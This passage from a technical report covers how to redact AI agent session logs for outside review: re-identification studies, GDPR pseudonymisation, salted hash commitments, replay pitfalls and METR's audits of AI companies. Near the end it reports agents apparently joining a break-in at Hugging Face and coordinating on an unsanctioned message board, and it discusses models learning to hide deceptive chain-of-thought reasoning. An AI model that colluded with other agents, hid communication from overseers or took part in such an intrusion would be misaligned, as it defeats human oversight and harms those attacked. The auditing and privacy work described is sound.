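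Numbers left in a redacted session can be enough to identify a customer. Xu and colleagues tested an attacker who knew how many database rows belonged to each customer. The exported records still showed how many rows the workflow had selected, and the attacker identified the right customer from that count alone in 97 of 240 runs. The figure was the same for all 15 ways of preparing the records, including those that left no trace of a name.

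The order of an agent's actions can also reveal which product a company uses. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports that a program could identify the coding agent that produced a session nearly 90% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Deleting the model's name from a record may therefore not conceal the supplier.

### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI. The interviewer asked the 125 scientists among them to describe a recent research project from first idea to final output. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) tested whether those descriptions matched published work.

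A language model first selected the 24 interviews that discussed at least one specific publication. A second model with web search then proposed matching publications and rated its confidence in each. Seven interviews had a match with the highest rating. Li checked all seven by hand and accepted six. The project in the remaining interview was probably still under review.

Linking an interview to a paper with several authors only narrows the search to a team, but some of the six works were single-author theses. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

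Li succeeded with six of the 24 interviews attempted, or 25%, but had chosen those 24 because they mentioned publications. The six are about 5% of all 125 interviews, though Li didn't attempt the other 101.

Li told Anthropic about the results the day after the release, and suggested withdrawing the interviews and asking the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the terms of consent on the dataset's page but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. A company spokesperson says in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* that Anthropic follows "rigorous de-identification protocols" in research where people expect anonymity.

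Consent may justify publishing the interviews, but it doesn't affect whether the redaction worked. Some participants also implicitly criticised colleagues, who could suffer if a reader identified the speaker. The shop would have a weaker defence than Anthropic because Dana only asked for a refund and never agreed to publication.

Lermen and colleagues later tried to identify the scientists in 33 of the same 125 interviews, choosing those who had talked about their past research. Their agent named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of these correct and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. In the other 22 cases, the agent refused or gave no name. Accounts that put the result at 9 of 125 count all the scientists, not just the 33 in this test. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the right answers, so both this count and Li's depend on the researchers'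 own judgement.

### Forum accounts, conversations and location data

Lermen and colleagues selected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names and links from a summary of each user's posts, asked an agent to find the person, and used the LinkedIn pages to check its answers. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly. The researchers expect most pseudonymous accounts to be much harder to identify, because people who publish their real names have less reason to hide other details.

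In a larger test, a program tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000. At a setting where 99% of its matches were correct, it found the right account for 45.1% of the profiles. An adaptation of an older method that had identified people from their Netflix film ratings found the right account for 0.1%.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could identify people from redacted ChatGPT conversations. A model chose 30 conversations with privacy-relevant content from 1,916 sessions, and the researchers masked the names, email addresses and file paths. They gave all 30 to an agent with web access, which correctly named one person from clues that were individually too weak to identify anyone, including a research topic, a rough location and the dates of some events. The researchers could confirm the name because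 the conversations came from a group of at most 12 people.

The same study used search histories that AOL released in 2006. The researchers selected 40 histories in which the same places, jobs or interests recurred. From these, the agent identified 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence.

An agent can identify people from location data, which contains no conversation. For *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) recruited 43 consenting people in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone locations around their real homes and workplaces. The researchers searched the web themselves and found enough public information to identify 25 of the participants. Their agent named 18 of those 25 (72%), or 42% of all 43, and gave one wrong name. An attempt cost $2.24 and took 17 minutes on average.

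None of these studies used real agent sessions, and the resemblance varies.

| Material | Similar to agent sessions | Different from agent sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with scientists | Detailed descriptions of one project | The interviewer asked for those descriptions |
| ChatGPT conversations | Clues build up over many messages | The study excluded conversations that were mostly about debugging |
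| Search histories | Research agents also record search queries | Each history had more than 200 queries from one person |
| Forum accounts | Informal text about work and interests | The authors had chosen to write in public |
| Location data | Timestamps, and sometimes addresses | Repeated visits reveal a home and a workplace |

A single refund session contains much less about Dana than any of these records does. A long coding or research session is probably most like the interviews, since both describe a project in detail. Such a session may be easier to link to a company or project than to the employee who started it.

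### Pseudonymised and anonymous data under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. Pseudonymised data can't be linked to a person without additional information kept separately, such as the shop's table showing that `EMAIL_1` is Dana's address. The data is still personal data for the shop, which has the table. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, which doesn't relate to an identifiable person. The regulation also doesn't protect companies as such, so a supplier worried about its wholesale prices has to rely on contracts and trade-secret law.

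Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, someone is identifiable if the organisation or anyone else could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used, taking account of cost, time and available technology. Thees and colleagues argue that cheap AI agents make this test easier to meet. That seems right for people with a large public footprint. But in their study, 16 of the 43 participants weren't identifiable even by household, so two sessions in the same release could have different legal statuses.

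The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered pseudonymised data held by a recipient without the key in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. The case began after the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, according to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors for comments on compensation. It sent some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the auditing company Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told the people who commented that Deloitte might receive their data.

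The court made three main findings before sending the case back to a lower court:

- A personal opinion is information about the person who expressed it.
- Pseudonymised data isn't personal data for everyone in all cases. If a recipient can't identify the people, it may not be personal data for that recipient.
- The duty to inform people depends on what the organisation that collected the data could identify at the time, whatever the recipient can do later.

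Pseudonymised data can still be personal data for a recipient who doesn't have the key. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) notes that the comments would still be personal data for Deloitte if it could work out who wrote them by cross-checking other information. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, these rules define personal data and pseudonymisation in the same way as the GDPR.

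Under the ruling, the shop should tell customers in advance that outside reviewers may receive their data, even in pseudonymised form. Whether the redacted session is personal data for the reviewer too depends on what else the reviewer can find. It may be personal data if Dana's photo of the crushed parcel is easy to locate.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, takes a similar view in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026), which accept that the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. The European Commission had proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR, but a compromise text of 21 May 2026 deletes it, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

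### Releasing less detail and fewer sessions

The shop can make Dana harder to single out by replacing "2 March" with "March" and "$42.00" with "under $50". However, a reviewer could then no longer check whether the refund met a 30-day limit or see that the agent had paid $2 too much.

Sometimes the reviewer doesn't need the identifying details. When Xu and colleagues removed seven counts from one version of their records, the attack based on row numbers stopped working, and their original diagnostic program still repaired all 210 faults. They didn't repeat the test with their second, independently written program, which may have needed those counts.

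Using new pseudonyms for each session makes it harder to link several sessions to one customer. Xu and colleagues measured how often a program ranked a pair of sessions with the same customer and input data above a pair with different customers and data, where guessing would score 0.5. The program scored 1.0 in all three workflows when pseudonyms were reused across sessions, and 0.50, 0.88 and 0.96 when each session had new ones, so other details still linked many sessions in two of the workflows. New pseudonyms also prevent a reviewer from telling whether the agent made repeated mistakes with the same customer.

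Releasing fewer sessions per person also makes people harder to identify. Lermen and colleagues divided each Reddit user's posts into two halves, one from each of two sets of film forums, and tried to match the halves. At a setting where 90% of matches were correct, they correctly matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more films in both.

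A smaller sample gives a less precise estimate of the agent's error rate. The shop could keep the sample large by including only one session per customer, though this would under-represent customers who complain often.

### Testing a release by trying to identify people

Before sharing the records, the shop can ask a tester to identify the customers in a sample. The shop knows who the customers are, so it can check the tester's answers more reliably than outside researchers could check identifications from the Anthropic interviews.

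The result depends on what the tester knows and how hard they try, as Xu and colleagues' basic and thorough matching programs showed. If the records are going to a supplier, the tester should have that supplier's delivery lists. For a public release, the tester should have web search and a capable AI agent. The sample should include customers with a large online presence, because an average over all customers could hide the people most at risk.

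The shop should count correct names, wrong names and missing answers separately. A wrong name can harm someone who has no connection with the session. An AI model's refusal shouldn't count as evidence that the redaction worked, because Li found that people can get around such safeguards. If the tester makes a serious attempt at 50 sessions and identifies nobody, the 95% upper confidence limit on the identification rate is still about 6%.

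The shop should also check that the records are still useful, as Xu and colleagues did. It could plant a few wrong refunds and see whether a reviewer can find them after redaction.

Searching the web for real customers intrudes on their privacy. Thees and colleagues used consenting participants, and the shop could similarly ask staff to act as customers. This is safer, but invented complaints may contain fewer revealing details than real ones.

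A good result also becomes less reliable over time. Li notes that more interviews may become identifiable as the scientists publish their unfinished papers and AI models improve. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026) recommends documenting the process and reassessing anonymised data periodically. If the shop finds a problem later, it can withdraw records from a controlled system, but it can't recall copies that the public has downloaded.

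### Contracts and controlled access

A contract can forbid the reviewer to identify anyone, share the records or combine them with other data. It gives the shop a remedy if the reviewer breaks it, but it doesn't bind someone who steals the files. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* reports that participants considered contracts useful but possibly insufficient when the parties differ in technical ability or influence. They also stressed outside audits and re-evaluation every two to three years.

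The contract should cover the reviewer's AI tools, because these can identify people without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables with one person in common and asked an ordinary analytical question. Claude 4.5 identified that person in 77% of cases. Telling the model to protect privacy reduced this to 7% and lowered its task completion score only from 97% to 92%. When the user asked it to find a particular person in the anonymous table, the same instruction lowered the score from 99% to 45%. Such an instruction might therefore be too restrictive for a reviewer who has to check whether two records belong to the same customer.

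With controlled access, the reviewer reads the records on a system run by the shop or a trusted third party, with no internet connection and no way to copy files. This prevents the web searches that most of these studies relied on, though a reviewer may still recognise someone from memory. Controlled access also slows the work, and the reviewer may not be able to use their own analysis software. If the shop runs the system, it may be able to see which sessions interest the reviewer, which is awkward when the shop is under investigation. But the shop can leave exact dates and amounts in the records, so the reviewer can check the 30-day limit and every payment the agent made.

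## Keeping a redacted session verifiable and replayable

A reviewer can't tell from reading a redacted copy whether the shop hid only Dana's details or also changed the refund amount. Cryptographic hashes let the reviewer check this without seeing the hidden values. Replaying the copy or comparing it with another session needs separate care, because replacing a value can change what the harness does.

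### A hash chain over the refund session

Many replay tools use hashes to match requests, and hashes can also reveal tampering. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same value under a hash function such as SHA-256.

In a hash chain, each hash also covers the one before it. For the refund session, where ‖ means joining two pieces of data:

- h₁ = H(starting value ‖ event 1)
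- h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ event 2)
- h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ event 3)
- h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ event 4)
- h₅ = H(h₄ ‖ event 5)

The last value, h₅, is the head of the chain, and it depends on every character of all five events. Suppose the shop sends h₅ to the reviewer on the day of the refund, and somebody later changes $42.00 to $24.00 in event 4. Event 4 then no longer matches the stored h₄. If the forger recalculates h₄, the stored h₅ no longer matches. If the forger recalculates h₅ too, the record is consistent again, but its head differs from the one the reviewer already has.

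Several agent tools work this way. If someone edits or removes a chained entry in the coordination program Bernstein, verification fails at exactly that entry, according to Bernstein's *deterministic replay*. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an agent permission service whose checker also distinguishes a missing row from an altered one.

A forger who can rewrite the whole log can pass all of these checks unless someone else has a copy of the head. *aiAuthZ* therefore lets the operator copy the head to storage that forbids overwriting, or to a public log. Msebenzi (2026) proposes a standard chain for agent records in a draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards. In that draft, the agent's operator signs the records, so the signature alone can't protect a reviewer from an operator who rewrites them.

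### Hiding one field without breaking the chain

To recalculate h₂, the reviewer needs all of event 2, including Dana's phone number and the API token. If the shop replaces them with labels, the chain breaks just as it would after a forgery.

The solution is to hash the fields separately and build the chain from those hashes. *aiAuthZ* does something similar with whole entries. Its chain covers hashes of the content, so the chain can still be verified after the operator erases old content. The service also records the erasure in the chain.

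A plain hash is a poor way to hide a short value, however. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can try all ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers in ten seconds and find the match. An email address has more possible values, but a supplier with the shop's customer list needs to try only the addresses on it. The same attack works on the hash of a whole event if the phone number is the only part the attacker doesn't know.

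Some formats keep hashes of this kind. Veridic's *Evidence Envelope Specification* (2026) defines a redaction receipt that preserves the SHA-256 hash of the original value. If that value is a phone number and is hashed without an added secret, anyone with the receipt can recover the number.

Adding a secret random salt prevents the attack. For each field, the shop calculates a commitment

c = H(salt ‖ value)

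With a salt of 128 random bits, an attacker who guesses the right phone number still has about 3 × 10³⁸ salts to try, which would take around 10²² years at the same speed. The salt has to stay secret for as long as the value does. This differs from password storage, where a site usually keeps the salt next to the hash, so anyone who steals both can still test guesses.

The lookup result in event 2 has seven fields. The shop might release them like this.

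| Field | What the reviewer receives |
|---|---|
| Order number | 8841 and its salt |
| Amount | $42.00 and its salt |
| Customer's name, email and phone number | A pseudonym and a commitment for each |
| API token and hostname | A label and a commitment for each |

The reviewer calculates the first two commitments from the values and salts, and takes the other five from the shop. The reviewer hashes the seven together to get the lookup result's value in the chain, then continues to h₅. If h₅ matches the head received on the day of the refund, the order number and amount are the ones the shop sealed, and the shop has hidden five fields in the lookup result. If the reviewer later needs the phone number, the shop can reveal it with its salt, and the reviewer can check that it is the original. *Mandato* (2026) describes a system that enforces limits on agents and, for this reason, stores commitments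 in place of sensitive tool arguments.

A matching head doesn't prove that the pseudonyms are right. If the agent had opened a stranger's order, the shop could label both customers `EMAIL_1` and every hash would still match. One fix is for the shop to use the same salt for every copy of the same value in a session. Equal commitments then prove that the hidden values are equal, though the shop could still make equal values look different by using two salts. The reviewer could also pick a few hidden fields at random and ask to see them on the shop's premises.

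Free text is harder because the shop has to decide how to divide it before sealing the record. Dana's address is in the middle of her first message. If the shop commits to the whole message as one field, it can hide the address only by hiding the complaint too. If it commits to each word separately, it can hide almost anything later, but it needs a salt and a commitment for every word. Storing each message once and having later model requests refer to it would save the shop from dividing 24 copies of the same history.

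### Merkle trees and redactable signatures

With a simple chain of such hashes, a reviewer who receives only event 4 needs h₃, which stands for the first three events, and the hash of every later event to reach the head. In a log of 1,000 events, that would be 997 values. A Merkle tree needs far fewer in a long log. The shop hashes the events in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value, the root, is left. For the refund session, where L₁ to L₅ are the hashes of the events:

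- A = H(L₁ ‖ L₂)
- B = H(L₃ ‖ L₄)
- C = H(A ‖ B)
- root = H(C ‖ L₅)

To check event 4, the reviewer hashes it to get L₄, then needs L₃, A and L₅ to reach the root. That is one more value than the chain needs for event 4 of the refund session, but the tree needs only about ten hashes to check one event in a log of 1,000. *Right to History* (2026) cites a result by Crosby and Wallach that a 3 KB proof is enough for a log of 80 million events.

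*MemMark* (2026) combines these methods in a system for tracing changes to an agent's memory. It commits to each sampled decision together with a random value, then builds a Merkle tree for the session and signs the root. Each record keeps its own path to the root, so an investigator can still check any record that survives a deletion.

Signing the root of a tree of salted commitments gives a simple redactable signature. The shop can then remove permitted parts of the session without the signer's help, and the signature remains valid for the rest, whereas an ordinary signature fails after any change. This is useful if an independent recording service signs the session and the shop redacts it afterwards. Some redactable schemes also hide the fact that anything was removed, and reviewers should refuse those schemes.

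### How Akmon marks what it removed

Akmon is an open-source tool that records sessions of AI coding agents and can export a redacted copy. Its developer, Radoslav Tsvetkov, explains the file format in *AGEF explained*. Each prompt, tool argument and tool result is a separate object, named by the SHA-256 hash of its contents. Events refer to these objects by hash, and each event also includes the hash of the previous event.

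Akmon redacts an object by replacing it with a marker that holds the original's hash and size, the reason for the change and the time. This is better than silent deletion because the reviewer can see where something is missing and why. But the format has three weaknesses for external review.

The first is that someone could guess the redacted content and check the guess against the original hash, which is an unsalted SHA-256 hash of the object. If the argument of `lookup_order` is an object containing only Dana's address, a supplier with a list of 100,000 customers could test every address in a fraction of a second, and the recorded size would narrow the list further. The lookup result is safer only because it happens to contain a long random API token, which acts as a salt.

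Akmon also replaces whole objects, so if the full model request in event 3 is one object, removing Dana's address also removes the system prompt and the rest of the history. In *Sanitizing AI coding sessions before external review*, Tsvetkov advises developers to redact as few objects as possible, because heavy redaction stops the reviewer from following the session.

The redacted copy is also only weakly linked to the original. A marker has a different hash from the object it replaces, so the events that refer to it change, and so does the head. A signature on the original head therefore doesn't verify the copy, as Akmon's *Trust and threat model* explains for any altered record. The copy's manifest gives the format version, the session's identifier and head, the times and the number of events, but it has no field for the original session's head. The checks that Akmon lists for an imported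 file cover only the file itself, so somebody at the shop could change $42.00 to $24.00 in an object they hadn't marked as redacted, rebuild the chain, and produce a copy that passes those checks.

A reviewer who already has the original head could in principle catch this by putting the original hashes from the markers back into the events, recalculating the chain and comparing the result with that head. The check works as long as the redaction changed nothing else in the events.

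Tsvetkov reports that a medical-device team used Akmon to give an auditor three sessions with patient IDs and a vendor's name redacted, and that the auditor verified each file offline. That check would have shown that the files were intact, but not that they matched the originals.

### Replaying the redacted copy

Most replay tools find each recorded answer with a key calculated from the request. Suppose the shop replaces Dana's address with `EMAIL_1` in the lookup result but forgets to replace it in the next model request.

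1. The harness requests the lookup and receives the redacted result, which contains `EMAIL_1`.
2. It adds this result to the history and builds its next model request.
3. The recorded request for event 3 still contains dana@example.com, so the keys differ and the replay stops with a miss.

The shop can fix this by replacing the address everywhere, including in the customer's message that starts the replay and in any file the harness reads to build its prompts. It also has to recalculate the keys from the redacted requests and delete the old ones. An old key is a plain hash of the original request, so anyone with the redacted text could fill in one address after another until the hash matched.

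Consistent replacement works if the harness only passes the value along. It can fail if the harness's code does something with it.

| What the code depends on | Example | Effect of `EMAIL_1` or a similar label |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The harness rejects addresses without an @ sign | It never requests the lookup |
| Length | The harness cuts the history at 20,000 characters | It cuts at a different word |
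| Checksum | The harness checks the last digit of a card number | It rejects the card |
| Order | The harness sorts customers by address and takes the first | It may choose a different customer |
| Calculation from the value | The harness makes a refund ID by hashing the address | The refund request no longer matches |

Realistic substitutes solve some of these problems. The shop could use an email address of the same length at a reserved domain, or a fake card number with a valid last digit. Preserving alphabetical order among many customers is harder, and it reveals a little about their names. If the code hashes a replaced value, the shop has to recalculate every later value that depends on it.

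Chronicle matches by boundary name and count, which avoids the misses but may hide their cause. If a replaced value makes the harness request the wrong refund, the replay will still return the old confirmation. Chawla and Koul designed Chronicle to remove secrets before saving the record, while keeping the structure that its tests check.

Tsvetkov recommends replaying a redacted Akmon session in a sandbox before sharing it. In *Replay AI coding sessions deterministically*, he explains that the replay compares recorded fields and hashes, not their meaning. A clean replay therefore shows that the redacted copy is internally consistent. This check works only for sessions from Akmon's own agent, because Akmon does not replay records imported from other tools.

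If no substitute both works in the harness and meets the privacy rules, the shop can prepare one copy for reading and another for replay. Harn's export code has separate "sanitized" and "replay only" modes.

### Giving redacted text to a live model

When a reviewer continues a redacted session with a live model, the model receives a different prompt from the original. Its output is therefore evidence only of how it responds to the redacted prompt.

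Redacting a value can reverse the result of an investigation. In the $8,841 session, the agent mistook the order number for the price. Suppose the shop replaces 8841 with `ORDER_1` because order numbers can identify customers. The model can no longer confuse the two numbers, so 200 continuations might produce no wrong refunds. The reviewer would conclude that the mistake was a rare accident, when the original prompt might cause it 30% of the time.

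Some labels can also cause the opposite error by making a task impossible, as generic redaction did for nearly all the tasks in the SlotGuard tests.

The safest approach is for the shop to run the continuations on the original record while the reviewer watches, and then redact the outputs. If the reviewer has to work with the redacted copy, the shop could first run the original and redacted prompts many times and report how often each leads to a wrong refund. Similar rates would support using the redacted prompt for that question, but not for others.

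### Comparing redacted sessions

Redaction can also create or hide differences between two sessions. Suppose the agent starts a rerun by reading the refund policy, which contains the shop's own email address. If the shop numbers its labels separately in each session, in order of appearance, Dana's address becomes `EMAIL_1` in the original and `EMAIL_2` in the rerun.

| Address in the original | Address in the rerun | How the shop labels addresses | What the comparison reports |
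|---|---|---|---|
| dana@example.com | dana@example.com | New numbers in each session | A difference that isn't real |
| dana@example.com | alex@example.com | `[EMAIL]` for every address | No difference, though the agent opened a stranger's order |
| dana@example.com | alex@example.com | One table for both sessions | The real difference |

The shop should therefore use one table of pseudonyms for all the sessions it expects the reviewer to compare, even though this makes it easier to link those sessions to one customer. Sphinx has the same rule for successive versions of a document, because the list of changes between versions is meaningful only if the same original value always gets the same label.

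A value that the detector misses reveals more in a comparison than in a single record. If the detector catches Dana's email address in the original but misses it in the rerun, the comparison shows `EMAIL_1` beside dana@example.com. The reader then knows which address `EMAIL_1` stands for everywhere else it appears, including in any other session that uses the same table.

The shop can test for all of these problems by comparing the two original sessions, then the two redacted ones. Both comparisons should show differences at the same steps. Where they don't, the shop can correct the labels or tell the reviewer which comparisons the redacted copies don't support.

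### Why one redaction test went well

In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, redaction barely affected a method for working out which agent wrote each part of a text. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words as it writes, which leaves a watermark in the text. An auditor who holds all the keys then looks for the one that best matches the text in overlapping windows of 64 tokens.

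With the original text, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent, depending on the number of agents and how they were connected. After redaction, accuracy dropped noticeably only in two arrangements with six agents.

This result doesn't carry over to most other review tasks. The watermark is spread across all the words an agent writes, so losing a few of them hardly weakens it. The evidence that an agent opened the wrong customer's order may be in a single email address, and replacing that address with a typed label removes the evidence. The test may also have been easy because there was little to redact. The paper doesn't report how many passages it replaced, and its source file has "nopii" in its name, where PII usually stands for personally identifiable information.

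Removing agents' names from a record can make it much harder to identify which one caused a failure, as another experiment in the same paper shows. A model read records of failed tasks and had to name the agent responsible. With one way of prompting the model, it was right 54.33% of the time when the records included agents' names and 4.17% when they didn't. Using the watermark to recover the agents' identities raised accuracy to only 24.45%.

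Rewriting the text damages the watermark more than labels do. Replacing 10% of the segments with text that had no watermark reduced token accuracy by 5.6 points. The method also requires control over how the model chooses its words, so a company that uses a hosted model can't add the watermark itself.

### An order of work

The order of the steps matters, since a seal that the shop makes after redaction can't show what the original contained. A sensible sequence is:

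1. **Seal the original.** When the session ends, the shop divides the record into fields, makes a salted commitment to each and signs the head or root. It then gives that value to the reviewer or an independent timestamp service. The seal covers only what the recorder captured. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes any guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. A seal also can't reveal a record that was false when the shop captured it.
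2. **Redact a copy.** The shop checks the original against its seal first, because some tools, including Akmon's redaction command, don't do this automatically. It then applies one table of replacements to every session in the release.
3. **Log the changes.** For each one, the log gives the event, the field, the type of content, the replacement and the reason. It leaves out the original value and any plain hash of it.
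4. **Replay both versions.** The shop replays the original and the copy on an isolated machine with the same matching rule. If the original replays without a miss and the copy doesn't, the redaction has broken something.
5. **Compare the copy with the original.** Every difference should have an entry in the log, and every entry should correspond to a difference. Someone other than the person who redacted the copy should do this, preferably from outside the shop. If they find a mistake, the shop should correct the table and make a new copy from the original, since a patch to one event can leave the old value in another.
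6. **Release the copy.** The reviewer receives the redacted record, the log, the salts for the visible fields, the commitments for the hidden ones and the matching rule that the replay used. The shop keeps the original, the table of pseudonyms and the remaining salts under encryption until the review ends, in case the reviewer asks it to reveal a field.

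## How external reviewers have worked with agent records

Outside reviewers have mostly worked with material that was less well prepared than a redacted copy with a log of changes and a commitment for each hidden field. In the best-documented reviews of AI companies, the reviewers read the full material under terms that limited what they could publish, and redactions were made later, in the public report.

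| Arrangement | What the reviewer reads | What the public reads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer sends out a redacted file | The redacted sessions | Sometimes the same file | The reviewer can't see what the developer hid |
| The reviewer works on the developer's premises | Full records | A report that the developer may redact | The developer controls the time and the supply of data |
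| The reviewer writes a private report, then a public one | Whatever the developer shares | A version without confidential details | Readers depend on the reviewer's judgement of what to leave out |

The medical-device team that gave its auditor three redacted Akmon sessions used the first arrangement. Most public evidence about the other two comes from METR, a nonprofit evaluator that describes the terms of its reviews in some detail.

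### Judging a company's redactions

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions of their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared both the full draft and the version with its planned redactions. It asked for public comment on four points:

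- what kind of material the redactions covered, and how much
- whether the company's stated reasons for them were sound
- whether they struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any hidden passage affected the reviewers' disagreements with the report

The redactions were fairly small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data, trains its models and changes them between generations, and the status of some internal research. Anthropic gave misuse and commercial sensitivity as its reasons, and METR agreed that all the hidden material fell under one or the other. The public version marks each redaction where it occurs. A reviewer's confirmation that the marks are complete allows readers to be fairly confident that nothing is missing elsewhere.

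Only one group of redactions affected METR's assessment. It covered how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between an earlier model and Opus 4, and how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. METR accepted that the details should stay hidden but asked for a summary, which Anthropic added. METR couldn't directly verify one of the hidden figures, an estimate of how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4.

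Being able to ask questions was at least as useful as seeing the hidden text, because it led to a correction that a reviewer with only a redacted file would probably never have learned was needed. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had never penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought. A model trained that way might learn to leave such reasoning out. Anthropic first indicated that training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When the reviewers asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

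The reviewers also wanted to check the checklist answers by talking to employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, the reviewers had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. That is weak confirmation, and readers can't check the answers themselves because they remain confidential.

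Anthropic could examine the review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement, but it made no changes. METR agreed with the company that the risk was low but disputed some of its reasoning. It also recommended that Anthropic document incidents more thoroughly and share them with reviewers. The reliability of a company's statement that it has found no worrying incidents depends on how well it searched for them.

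METR has since reviewed parts of Anthropic's February and August 2026 risk reports, so this type of review is becoming routine for at least one company.

### What a redaction summary statement assures

The *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 opens with a redaction summary, in which METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, none of the four companies involved redacted anything that mattered to its conclusions.

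Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information with METR. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved what METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

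The statement is useful because it comes from someone who has seen the hidden material. A reader who trusts the reviewer can rule out the worst case, in which a company removes a fact that would undermine the conclusions and nobody mentions it. The statement gives much less assurance on several other points.

The text doesn't show how much the companies removed. METR acknowledges that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note, and that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

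Importance also depends on the question the reader is asking. Suppose an auditor concludes that the shop's agent rarely overpays customers, and the shop strikes out a paragraph about how often the agent opens the wrong customer's order. The auditor could honestly call that paragraph unimportant to the conclusion, but Dana would want to read it.

The statement also doesn't cover anything the reviewer never received. Any company could have left the exercise silently, for any reason, before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether only four companies ever took part or a fifth withdrew because of what the reviewers were finding.

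The report on the OpenAI incident includes a similar statement, but the terms were more favourable to the company. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although the reviewers had the right to describe the scope and terms of their work in general. When OpenAI removed something, the two sides tried to agree on words to mark the gap. If they had failed to agree on how to describe an important redaction, METR would have said so in the statement. One of the marked gaps concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the main model in the incident, which anyone looking for the cause would want to know.

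### Six days at OpenAI

After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined full agent records at OpenAI. They had planned to stay two days but spent six there, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. According to METR, the reviewers took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but couldn't search the company's systems themselves.

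The reviewers' two main sources were the agents' transcripts and a copy of an unsanctioned message board the agents had used to communicate. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. METR still had to establish how much of the agents' activity the transcripts covered, and the answer changed a great deal between visits.

| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI chose them | Estimated coverage |
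|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | A search for signs of the intrusion | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | The same set, about 285 in total | As above | About 30% of activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | A search for any use of the main message board | A bit over 90% of activity on the board |

To estimate coverage, the team picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. On the second visit, 15 of the messages were about the attack, and the team could trace only three of them. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25%, though a few of the failures were probably search errors.

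On the third visit, METR repeated the test with the larger set, and the results clearly improved. It found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages, and probably the right agent for six more. METR concluded that the agents in the set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. That may be slightly too strong, because with one failure in 100, the true figure could still be about 94.5%.

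The new selection rule was better partly because it was simpler. A search for signs of intrusion can miss whatever its designer didn't think to look for. Anyone can understand a search for every transcript that mentions the board, and can see what it would leave out, such as agents that communicated only elsewhere. METR found some communication through other channels and believes it was a small minority.

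Most of the transcripts still had short gaps. Some ended too early, and others had lost a segment when the agent's software environment restarted from an earlier state, which erased both the recent part of the record and the agent's memory of it. In one case, an agent noted in its reasoning after a restart that it had found messages it had written but didn't remember sending. METR estimates that restarts removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

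### Working out when each action happened

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. The reviewers needed those timestamps to establish which of the hundreds of agents working at once had done something first and which had copied it. OpenAI said it couldn't recover the timestamps with the time and computing power available.

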